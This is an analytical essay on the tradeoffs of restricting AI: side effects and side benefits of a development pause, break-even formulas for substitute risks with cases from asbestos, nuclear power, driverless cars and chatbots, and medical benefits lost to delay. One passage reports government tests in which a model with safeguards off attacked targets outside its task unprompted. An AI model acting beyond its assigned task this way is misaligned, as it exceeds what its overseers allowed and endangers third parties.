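Compared with unrestricted progress, the order is clearly worthwhile. If the developers were going to stop for five months anyway, it does slightly more harm than good, because it adds only one month to the pause and still causes all of its fixed harm. It breaks even when it adds a month and a half.

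A company's announcement of a pause does not settle which row applies. The second row requires all the leading developers to stop, because one company's pause leaves its competitors free to continue. The developers may also be stopping because they expect a government order, in which case dropping the order would end the voluntary pause too. Restraint that would happen without a rule may also take a worse form. If the likely alternative is a hurried ban after a disaster, an early and carefully written rule deserves credit for avoiding that ban's side effects. Wiener blamed some regulatory side effects on this kind of haste.

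The two most detailed accounts of a halt disagree on the same question. Scher and colleagues compare their treaty with a race to superintelligence and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that life without superintelligence is dangerous too, since 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, many of which he thinks superintelligence could prevent. Both are right that the alternative to their preferred course carries risk. But Scher and colleagues also mention options besides a halt and a race, including government licensing and a single international project. They reject these because neither regulators nor an international body would know how to make superintelligence safe. If governments would otherwise adopt licensing, an analyst should credit the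 treaty only with its improvement over licensing.

The baseline also changes over time. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a model trained at the 10²⁴ limit in a few years will probably be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained at that limit in 2025. An analyst who assumes the limit will always block the same capabilities will overstate its protection, unless the treaty's ban on research also works.

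### Fourteen ways a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. He gives no probabilities but calls the possibilities "many and quite plausible". The table sorts them into Graham and Wiener's four kinds of risk tradeoff, assuming the target risk is a worldwide catastrophe from AI that its makers cannot control. The last column lists signs an analyst could look for.

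| Side effect | Kind | Evidence that it is happening |
|---|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, and people refuse a later one | Offset | Support falls once the pause ends, and opponents of a second pause cite the first |
| Bad rules produce paperwork instead of safety | Offset | Spending on compliance rises, but testers find no more faults before release |
| Work goes underground or to less careful states | Offset | Researchers and chips move abroad, or unregistered sites use as much power as a data centre |
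| Governments ignore the warnings, no disaster follows, and the people who warned lose credibility | Offset | Officials cite the false alarm when they refuse to fund safety work |
| Chips and algorithms improve during the pause, and AI leaps ahead afterwards | Offset | Chip stocks and efficiency grow while the largest training run stays the same size |
| AI companies and their allies close ranks against safety researchers | Offset | Safety teams lose staff, money and seats on advisory bodies |
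| The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value, and states compete harder | Offset, or substitution if it leads to war | Governments give the pause as a reason for larger AI budgets |
| Parties to an agreement cheat, or accuse each other of cheating | Offset, or substitution if it leads to war | Inspectors find undeclared chips, or states expel inspectors |
| The economy shrinks, and people fight over what is left | Substitution | Output falls further in countries that paused than in similar ones that did not |
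| The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers | Substitution | Attacks succeed that a more advanced model could have stopped |
| The enforcement apparatus becomes a tool of repression | Substitution | Officials use inspection powers on matters unrelated to AI |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | Substitution | Governments renew it without checking the conditions for ending it |
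| A military exemption moves work into the armed forces | Transformation | Staff and contracts move to defence, and developers publish fewer safety tests |
| The campaign produces extremists and hardens opinion | Transformation | Threats against AI workers increase, and views of AI split along party lines |

Some of these placements are debatable. No risk transfers appear because the target risk threatens everyone on earth, which leaves no "other people" to transfer it to. The two transformations count as such because the new harm would fall mostly on a particular group, such as people in the path of new weapons. A narrower target risk would change the sorting. If a country restricts AI to protect its own residents from accidents during testing, and the testing moves abroad, the restriction transfers the risk to people who live near the new sites or use the same networks.

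More than half of the fourteen side effects are offsets. These are the simplest to weigh because the analyst can subtract them from the reduction in target risk without comparing different kinds of harm. Comparisons involving repression or a permanent loss of useful AI are harder.

Adding up all fourteen side effects would overstate the danger, because some are unlikely to occur together and others cannot. Governments cannot both ignore the calls for a pause and make the pause permanent. Work is most likely to move elsewhere if enforcement is weak, while repression is most likely if enforcement is strong. Four of the side effects come from campaigning and can happen even if no government adopts a restriction. Someone deciding whether to start a campaign should count these four, but an official deciding whether to sign a finished treaty should mostly leave them out, because that harm has already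 happened.

Bostrom explains that the side effects of a pause depend on what kind it is. A leading developer that uses part of its lead to take extra precautions needs no new regulator, and its pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But that pause would be short, because leads are currently only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it increases the risks of bureaucracy, military takeover of the work, and a pause that lasts too long. Bostrom thinks this last risk is greater if the moratorium comes from a mass movement against AI than if officials impose it for practical reasons. A worldwide ban with good inspections could avoid exempting the military, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue, so a mistake in the ban would be hard to undo.

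Bostrom describes how a pause could become permanent without anyone acting in bad faith. He compares launching superintelligence to getting into cold water. A swimmer who really means to go in keeps deciding to wait another minute, and officials could keep postponing a launch in the same way. A pause could also become permanent if the officials were always people with decades left to live, who personally gain from waiting. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, but not under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. The warning sign would be a series of short renewals, each reasonable on its own.

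None of the signs in the table proves that a pause caused the harm. Armies were buying AI and companies were lobbying before anyone proposed a pause. The analyst has to check whether these trends sped up after the pause began, and preferably whether they sped up more in places that paused. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (Lofstedt and Schlag, 2016) describes how, after the outbreak of mad cow disease, English regulators made surgeons remove tonsils with disposable instruments, for fear that reusable ones would spread the human form of the disease. Several hundred patients suffered excess bleeding and one died, and the regulators dropped the rule in less than a year. They could correct the mistake because bleeding after surgery shows up quickly and hospitals can count it, whereas a gradual loss of trust in safety researchers is much harder to measure.

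### Side benefits

A list of side effects can be one-sided even if every entry is true. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) argues that the whole method has this problem. Its users looked for extra harms from regulation but hardly ever for side benefits, so their conclusions leaned against regulating. They missed, for example, that the American limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which was meant to clean the air, also greatly reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide by exhaust fumes. Drugs can have side benefits too, such as aspirin, which doctors first prescribed for pain and fever and now use widely to prevent heart attacks.

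Rascoff and Revesz explain the bias historically. Risk-risk tradeoff analysis gained influence during two periods when American politicians wanted less regulation, after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and after the Republicans won Congress in 1994. Opponents of a rule could use it to argue that the rule was bad for health, which was especially useful where the law did not let an agency consider costs. People with other politics later adopted the method but still looked only for harm.

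Graham and Wiener acknowledged side benefits in 1995 but thought them rarer than countervailing risks. They argued that well-organised groups persuade regulators to move a risk onto people who have no say, and that nothing comparable produces side benefits. Rascoff and Revesz answer that this covers only transfers and transformations, which shift risk to other people, because no group would lobby to replace one danger to itself with another. The argument also explains only tradeoffs that come from lobbying, though Graham and Wiener themselves give several other causes. It is weak for a pause on AI, since most of Bostrom's fourteen items are offsets or substitutions, in which the same people bear the new risk.

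Officials can be biased toward the benefits of a restriction. Lofstedt and Schlag agree that the early case studies concentrated on harms, but they found that Sweden's environment ministry concentrated on benefits in a 2013 bill on chemicals. The bill listed the benefits to health and the environment and added that tougher rules could stimulate innovation, but it did not discuss the dangers of substitutes. Lofstedt and Schlag conclude that researchers may reasonably pay more attention to harms, because regulators will play them down. That might balance a public debate, but a sound estimate has to include both benefits and harms in the same calculation.

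Bostrom lists fourteen harms of an AI pause but gives its benefits, such as more money for safety research, only a sentence or two. Scher and colleagues acknowledge five drawbacks of a halt, including two that Bostrom leaves out: the United States would give up its lead in AI, and inspections might leak secrets. They also argue that a halt would help against war, mass unemployment and misuse of AI, so people who do not fear an AI takeover might still support it. In several cases, a claimed harm and a claimed benefit concern the same issue.

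| What the pause affects | Possible harm | Possible side benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | Governments notice AI's strategic value and compete harder | No state gets AI that makes a first strike tempting |
| Jobs | Investment falls and a recession follows | Automation slows, and workers have longer to adapt |
| Political power | Enforcers gain new means of control | Governments do not get stronger AI for surveillance and propaganda |
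| Safety research | Companies push back, and researchers lose influence | Governments fund the research as a milder alternative to a pause |
| Misuse | Defenders do without more advanced AI | So do attackers |

An analyst who lists only one column has assumed the answer. The entries in each row partly offset each other, and nobody has good evidence on which is larger. Which effects count as side benefits also depends on the risk the restriction targets. If the main concern is AI-assisted terrorism, less misuse is the purpose of the halt, so listing it as a side benefit would count it twice.

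In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB tells agencies to consider important side benefits as well as countervailing risks, and to judge both by the same standard of evidence as a rule's direct effects. Its example is stricter fuel-economy standards for light trucks, which may reduce pollution from refineries but also make the trucks less safe. Graham ran OMB's regulatory office when it issued this guidance, a year after Rascoff and Revesz published their criticism. The guidance applies to rules made by federal agencies, so neither a treaty nor a company's own pause has to meet it.

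### How many tradeoffs are real

Some critics went further and argued that many of the claimed countervailing risks did not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, reviewed many published cases, including airbags, fish, chlorinated water and asbestos. For each they asked why regulators had acted, why the new risk had appeared, how regulators could have avoided it, and whether the case was a good example of a tradeoff. They judged only a few to be good examples. In many of the others a safer alternative was available when regulators acted, and in some the new risk never appeared.

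In one rejected case, opponents of the American asbestos ban had warned that cars with other brake linings would crash more often. Hansen and colleagues found too little evidence for this. In another, they called the danger to workers who clean up waste sites hypothetical because no one had statistics on deaths in that work. But they cite estimates that researchers published in the 1990s, so the disagreement is partly about whether an estimate is enough.

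Graham and Wiener (2008), in a comment with the same title, replied that the review's own data showed many tradeoffs worth regulators' attention. They objected to how it chose and classified cases, and said its account of brake linings overlooked both the fuller discussion in *Risk vs. Risk* and the federal court's treatment of the question. They objected most to the idea that a tradeoff is not real if a better option exists, arguing that climate change is still a real risk even though cleaner energy is available. They added that some of the proposed alternatives had side effects too. For example, the review suggested replacing a petrol additive with ethanol without considering that farmers might clear forests to grow corn for it.

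Graham and Wiener have the better argument on this point. A safer alternative that regulators did not use did not help the people the rule harmed, and airbags killed children who could have sat in the back seat. But Hansen and colleagues are right that an avoidable side effect is a reason to write a better rule, not to abandon protection. They concluded that sound decisions should always take reasonable tradeoffs into account, as Graham and Wiener also recommend.

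A real side effect may also be too small to matter. Wiener gave the example of city ozone, which blocks some ultraviolet light. Industry groups used this to argue against a stricter ozone standard, and in 1999 a federal court told the Environmental Protection Agency to study it. The agency did, and in 2001 it proposed keeping the standard because it judged the extra skin cancers and cataracts negligible compared with the health gains. As Rascoff and Revesz note, two economists objected that the agency had given the scientific evidence too little weight.

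Hansen and colleagues asked how regulators could have avoided the side effect, and the same question is worth asking about each item on Bostrom's list. A government can prevent some of them when it drafts the restriction. It can leave out the military exemption, though its armed forces will resist, and specify the conditions for ending a pause. Preventing others creates new risks. To prevent a leap in capability after the halt, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as training, so inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as chips. They propose using interviews and whistleblowers, and they admit that the agreement creates some paths to authoritarian rule. They think this risk is smaller than on the current path, but that claim about the baseline needs its own evidence.

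## Counting substitute risks

People who lose access to a product usually still want what it did for them. Some go without, and others switch to a substitute that may be more dangerous. An analyst can calculate how much switching would cancel the benefit of a restriction.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a product does harm h each time someone uses it, and its substitute does harm k. If people used the product N times before the restriction, the total harm was N × h. Afterwards a share s of those uses moves to the substitute, and the harm is N × s × k, provided that the people who simply stop come to no harm. The restriction backfires when s × k is larger than h, or in other words when

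s > h/k

With h = 2 and k = 5, the limit is 2/5, or 40%. For 100 uses, the totals are as follows.

| Share that switches | Harm before | Harm after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | Harm halves |
| 40% | 200 | 200 | No change |
| 60% | 200 | 300 | Harm rises by half |

In the middle row, 60 out of 100 users have given up a harmful product, but the restriction has not reduced total harm. If the substitute is safer than the product, h/k is more than 1 and the restriction cannot increase total harm, however many users switch.

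The analyst should measure both harms per unit of use, such as a mile travelled or a unit of electricity, and count only the harm that switching adds. If a person uses twice as much of a weaker substitute, its harm per unit counts twice. Wiener gives the example of workers who clean up waste sites. Some die on the job, but they would have faced some danger in other work too, so the clean-up adds only the difference in risk.

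The simple rule assumes that going without is harmless. If it does harm u per use, the limit becomes

s > (h − u)/(k − u)

With u = 1 and the other figures unchanged, the break-even share of users who switch drops from 40% to 25%. If going without the product does more harm than using it (u > h), the restriction can backfire even when nobody switches.

The list of substitutes can also change. For *Types of risk transformation* (2012), Busby, Alcock and MacGillivray interviewed scientists, regulators and campaigners about a group of flame retardants and sat in on technical meetings. Replacing one retardant with another trades one risk for another, but only because everyone has already decided to use chemicals to stop things burning. An analyst comparing two chemicals should therefore ask whether the product needs either.

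### Asbestos brakes

The 1989 ban on most asbestos products, one of Sunstein's examples, was to take effect in three stages. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that it would cost $450–800 million and save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 if future lives were discounted as future costs were. More than 102 of the 148 would be saved by banning asbestos in brakes and similar friction products, because workers breathe in the dust when they make and repair them.

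In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the EPA's 1989 asbestos ban. The court objected that the agency had considered no option between the existing rules and a total ban, and that it had refused to assess the dangers of the substitutes. The judges wrote that "a death is a death," whether asbestos or its replacement causes it.

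The EPA had commissioned a study of brakes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. It concluded that many replacement materials would not be available soon and might or might not be safe. One author testified that extra deaths from skidding would outweigh the health gains, though the study only called for more research. A ban seemed reasonable to the judges for new cars, nearly all of which already had disk brakes without asbestos. But older cars had brakes designed around asbestos, and the EPA had not found out how well they would stop with other materials.

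A saving of 102 lives over thirteen years is about eight a year. Roughly 45,000 people died on American roads in 1989, so an increase of about 0.02% in road deaths would have cancelled the gain. Nobody showed that this increase would happen. The evidence would have had to come from testing brakes, because road deaths often change by more than a thousand from one year to the next, which is too much for accident statistics to reveal such a small increase.

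Two of the court's other criticisms change h in opposite directions. The EPA understated the harm from asbestos by stopping its count in 2000, although a young worker exposed in the 1990s could fall ill decades later. But it compared the ban with workplaces as they were, without assuming better dust control. The companies said stricter controls could cut exposure from friction products by up to 90%. With a 90% cut, the ban on brakes would account for only about 10 of the 102 lives, and one extra road death a year would have cancelled its benefit.

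The court made its own mistake about water pipes. The EPA expected the ban on asbestos pipe to save three or four lives, and the likeliest substitute was PVC, a plastic made from a carcinogen. The judges pointed to an EPA estimate that PVC plants might cause as many as 20 deaths a year, far more than the ban would prevent. But that estimate covers the plants' existing output, and the ban was responsible only for the extra PVC it would bring into use. By Wiener's reasoning, the relevant figure is the number of deaths from that extra PVC, which the ruling does not give.

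Rothschild (2023) used the EPA's internal records to dispute the usual account of the case, in which the agency worked on the asbestos ban for ten years and still forgot the substitutes. Most of the delay came from the law's slow procedures and from the Reagan White House, whose budget office tried to make the EPA hand responsibility for asbestos to the workplace safety agency. The EPA had also gathered extensive data, which indicated that substitute materials did not cause similar harm. The agency already knew the argument about brakes, because the budget office had claimed that extra crashes would kill far more people than the ban would save. The budget office also wanted the EPA to analyse about 30 uses of asbestos separately, but the agency lacked the data to do so.

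A congressional subcommittee concluded that the budget office was looking for a pretext to protect industry from the cost. That may be true, but the office was right that substitutes differ from one use to another, as the court's distinction between new and old cars shows. Yet if every ban requires 30 studies of substitutes, an opponent can block it just by asking for them. The court tried to limit this by requiring an agency to study a substitute only after someone produces credible evidence that it is dangerous.

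Under a 2016 change to the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA must ignore costs when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. It then weighs costs and other effects, including those on public health, when it chooses the restriction. IADC's *The EPAs March to Ban Asbestos 2020 Draft Risk Evaluation*, an article from an association of defence lawyers, quotes an EPA draft that found an unreasonable risk to workers from replacement asbestos brakes. That finding covers the risk from asbestos, but the choice of restriction also depends on the risks of the substitutes, including how well an old car stops without asbestos.

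### What replaced nuclear power

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany immediately closed almost half of its nuclear plants and decided to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. It estimated the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's blog post about the paper, *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), quotes its estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. These figures imply a value of at least $7.6 million per death, and the dollar total, unlike the number of deaths, depends heavily on that value.

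The study used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate what each plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running. The version published in a journal in 2022 gave a lower and wider range for the cost of the closures, €3–8 billion a year, with pollution deaths still the largest part. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident for the closures to look worthwhile.

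The break-even rule gives the same answer with less calculation. The research site Our World in Data estimates that accidents and air pollution cause about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from nuclear power, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, and 24.6 from coal. These averages make h/k about 0.1%, so closing a reactor causes more deaths than it prevents if coal replaces more than about 1/800 of its electricity. German coal plants are probably cleaner than the average used here, but they would have to be hundreds of times cleaner to change the result.

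The baseline is easier to dispute. Germany passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and did not extend the reactors' lives until 2010, months before the accident. Relative to the 2002 timetable, the 2011 decision mainly brought closures forward, so it caused fewer deaths than a comparison with reactors running indefinitely would suggest.

Part of the harm from Japan's nuclear shutdown came from higher electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) finds that prices rose when imported fuel replaced nuclear power, by more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. People then used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of the population. It compares these with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the Fukushima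 plant, and concludes that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident.

The margin of 48 deaths is far too small to support that comparison for the 21 cities alone, and the abstract of a later version leaves it out. It is also the wrong comparison for judging the shutdown, because closing reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The deaths from cold should be compared with those that future accidents would have caused, which the paper's comparison does not include. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that government campaigns to save electricity after the accident raised deaths on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Prices and campaigns changed over the same years, so it is difficult to say how many deaths each caused.

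### Driverless cars

When a city keeps driverless cars off its streets, people still make most of the same journeys in cars driven by humans. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, estimated how waiting for safer driverless cars would affect road deaths. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The earlier release saved more lives in nearly all of their simulated futures, and in some it saved over half a million more over several decades. There was little data from real driverless cars at the time, so they had to assume how safe the cars would be and how fast they would improve.

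There is now evidence for one company, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing the taxis' crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human crash rates on similar roads in the same cities. The taxis had about 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

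If driverless taxis do 85% less serious harm per mile than average human drivers, banning them would increase serious injuries if human drivers took over more than 15% of the miles, which they almost certainly would. But the 85% figure is uncertain because serious crashes are rare. If the true reduction were 40%, human drivers would have to take over more than 60% of the miles for a ban to increase serious injuries, so its effect would depend on how passengers travelled instead.

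Waymo employees wrote the study, although the crash data come from reports that companies must file with the federal government. The study also provides little evidence about deaths. Kalra and another RAND colleague, Susan Paddock, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as human drivers on that measure. Waymo's 56.7 million miles are about a fifth of that.

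The average human driver may also be the wrong substitute. That average includes drunk drivers and old cars, but a passenger who cannot get a driverless taxi might take an ordinary one with a sober driver and a newer car. In 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addressed the age of the cars by comparing injury claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those for recent human-driven cars with modern safety features. The taxis still had 90% fewer. Other passengers would have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home, and the taxis also drive empty between passengers, adding miles that no human would have driven.

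Waymo's results do not apply to other companies. California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A rule that treats every operator alike will therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others. To judge a particular city's ban, an analyst would need a survey of how passengers would otherwise have travelled, fatality figures from many more miles, and separate crash rates for each operator. The evidence already counts heavily against a ban on Waymo, at least on the kinds of road where it has driven.

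### Therapy and companion chatbots

In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Some people who would have used a therapy chatbot will find a human therapist. Others will wait for one, confide in a friend, or take the same problems to a general-purpose chatbot not designed for therapy. The law could help the first group and harm the last, and its overall effect depends on how many people are in each.

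Chatbot trials provide more evidence about the product than about its alternatives. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published one of the first randomised trials of a generative therapy chatbot, called Therabot. They gave it to about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by 51% on average among users, a larger improvement than on the waiting list. A good chatbot therefore looks better than nothing for people whose only alternative is to wait, and a ban would backfire even if none of them switched to anything else. But the researchers built Therabot for therapy and monitored its conversations, and a commercial app without that supervision could have a much larger h.

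Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, are harder to judge. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported that, in a four-week trial with 981 people, heavier users of a chatbot were lonelier and socialised less. Lonely people may also choose to use a chatbot more, so the trial does not establish how much harm the chatbot did. In a survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, 30 said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show what those students would have done without the app.

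In February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic conversation from the app, a change that resembles a restriction. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied users' posts and found reactions like those of people who had lost a partner, including signs of worse mental health. The posts are evidence that sudden withdrawal harmed people who were upset enough to write about it, but they don't show whether users later found human company, moved to another app or recovered by themselves.

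The same restriction could therefore help one group and hurt another. A lonely teenager might benefit from losing an app that replaces time with friends, while an adult on a waiting list might lose their only help. To judge such a rule, an analyst would need to follow users for months after they lose access, recording what they turn to and how they are doing. Comparing Illinois with similar states that have no such law would be a start, if someone also measures how much people in each state use general-purpose chatbots.

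### Withholding strong hacking tools

In 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos, and OpenAI limited access to the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would have the full version of Astra (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). According to OpenAI, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Defenders of computer systems also use such models to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Defenders without access to the stronger model keep using the weaker one they already have.

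Here nearly everybody switches, so the share s is close to 100%. The uncertain quantities are how much more damage attackers could do with the strong model and how much more defenders could prevent with it. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people would use the strong model, 10 of them attackers and the rest defenders.

| | Number | Effect of each with the strong model | Effect of each with the weaker one | Effect of withholding the strong one |
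|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 300 harm done | 100 harm done | 2,000 less harm |
| Defenders | 990 | 4 harm prevented | 2 harm prevented | 1,980 more harm |

Withholding the model from everyone barely helps, with a net gain of 20. Suppose that 90 of the defenders protect the most important systems and account for half of the harm that defenders prevent. If the developer gives the model to these 90 alone, the defenders' loss falls to 990 and the net gain rises to 1,010. Even if one of the ten attackers also gets access, the gain is still 810. In this example, limited access is better than both general release and complete secrecy, provided the developer chooses the right 90 defenders.

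A strong model can also do damage that nobody asked for. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulations with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, and an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task, without being told to, in 29.2% of runs (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. For this risk the substitute is safer, with h/k about 4.6, so switching to it cannot make the restriction backfire. The tests do not show how often the released version would do the same with its safeguards on, or how much an attacker would gain from it.

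Nobody outside the companies can yet fill in the table with real numbers. The most useful experiment would give some teams of defenders the strong model and similar teams the weaker one, have them all work on the same software, and count the flaws each team finds and repairs. Repairs matter because finding a flaw protects no one until it is fixed. Attackers' access to other models matters too, since the benefit of withholding the strong model lasts only until they get an equally strong one elsewhere.

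## Counting forgone benefits

A restriction on AI can also harm people who never look for a substitute, because a treatment that would have saved them arrives too late. The best-known version of this argument starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, as Bostrom thinks possible, each day of delay means nearly that many preventable deaths. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that letting people die for lack of an AI that someone had blocked was "a form of murder".

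A reply in Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI might end. If delaying life-saving AI is murder, as Andreessen argues, then so is releasing a lethal system, and the number of deaths is a better guide than the word "murder" for choosing between them. A delay would cause at most 170,000 deaths a day, and only if the delayed systems would have prevented every death on earth from the day of their release.

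### The cost of a year's delay

An analyst can work down from the ceiling with a short formula:

deaths from delay = D × a × f × T

D is the number of people who die each year, about 62 million, and a is the share of those deaths that the restricted systems would prevent once in full use. T is the length of the restriction in years, and f is the fraction of a delay in AI that becomes a delay for patients.

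| Share prevented (a) | Fraction reaching patients (f) | Deaths from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 62 million |
| 10% | 100% | 6.2 million |
| 1% | 100% | 620,000 |
| 1% | 25% | 155,000 |
| 0.1% | 25% | 15,500 |

Preventing 1% of all deaths worldwide would save nearly as many lives as eliminating breast cancer, which kills about 670,000 people a year.

The formula uses the share at full use because new treatments spread gradually. Suppose the restricted systems would prevent 0.25% of deaths in their first year, 0.5% in the second, 0.75% in the third and 1% from then on. A one-year delay postpones each step by a year, so an additional 0.25% of a year's deaths go unprevented in each of the first four years. The total is again 1% of a year's deaths, or 620,000, but only a quarter of them fall in the first year.

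Counting only deaths leaves out illness. A drug that clears up a skin disease may prevent almost no deaths and still matter a great deal to the people who take it. An analyst can instead use years of healthy life in the formula, which also accounts for the difference between treatments that add decades to a life and those that add months.

### Benefits that do not need the newest systems

The restrictions proposed so far would leave many kinds of medical AI alone. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, some of the strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians comes from breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, enrolled 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the other half, AI software scored each mammogram, sent those with a low or medium score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two, and marked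 suspicious areas to check.

An expert panel summarised the earlier results in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. Finding more cancers does not always help, because some tumours would never have made the woman ill. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round.

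Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with the software and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. They met their goal of showing that the new method was not more than 20% worse, but the difference could easily be chance, so they did not show that it was better. Screening with the software caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no more false alarms.

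If the difference in interval cancers is real, a year without the software means about 210 more of these cancers per million women screened. The data are compatible with anything from about 600 more to 300 fewer, and the trial did not measure deaths.

The software, Transpara, is a neural network for reading mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as already cleared by American and European regulators. MASAI began enrolling women more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would almost certainly not affect a program like Transpara, so patients could still benefit from it during a halt. An analyst should leave those benefits out of the share a.

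Fortune also asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Few people were calling for one in 2023, but a limit on general training runs would also block more capable general models that biologists and doctors might use, so some benefits in those fields would still be lost. Bostrom accepts that large medical advances could come from less advanced or more specialised AI, or without AI at all, and that an effective treatment for ageing would make it reasonable to wait considerably longer for superintelligence. He does not estimate how likely this is, but every disease that permitted research can cure reduces the harm of a delay.

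### What AI has done for drugs

Andreessen's largest claims are about new cures. As of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. In two large trials, 69–71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% of those on a placebo. Takeda also reported serious adverse events in 3.0% of patients on the drug and under 1% on placebo. An analyst would have to weigh that difference against the benefit.

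Zasocitinib is a doubtful example of an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020 by combining physics-based simulation with machine learning, but the company's head of research does not describe it as an AI drug.

Rentosertib has a better claim. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive and often fatal scarring of the lungs. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a 12-week trial in China that compared three doses with a placebo in 71 patients, who also continued their usual treatment. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among those taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Another review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug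 discovery loop*, puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres.

That is a promising result from about 18 people per group. In September 2026 Insilico began a trial with 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for a year. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after its start if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

AI seems to have helped most at the beginning of drug development. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico's researchers went from choosing the target protein to having a drug candidate in about 18 months. This usually takes three to five years, so they saved one and a half to three and a half years.

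The evidence that AI-developed drugs work is weaker. *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (City News Service, 2026) quotes Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, as saying that these drugs have not yet had a higher success rate in patients, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials. In a 2024 analysis, 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1, which tests safety in a small group. Only about 40% passed phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work. That rate is no better than usual, though the sample was small. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got past an early trial after the company Verge Genomics identified it with AI.

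By the FDA's rough figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25–30% of those pass phase 3, so about six of every 100 candidates succeed. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 85% and changed nothing else, about eight would succeed. That is a real gain, but far from a cure for most diseases. The gain would disappear if the extra drugs that pass phase 1 were safe but ineffective and failed later.

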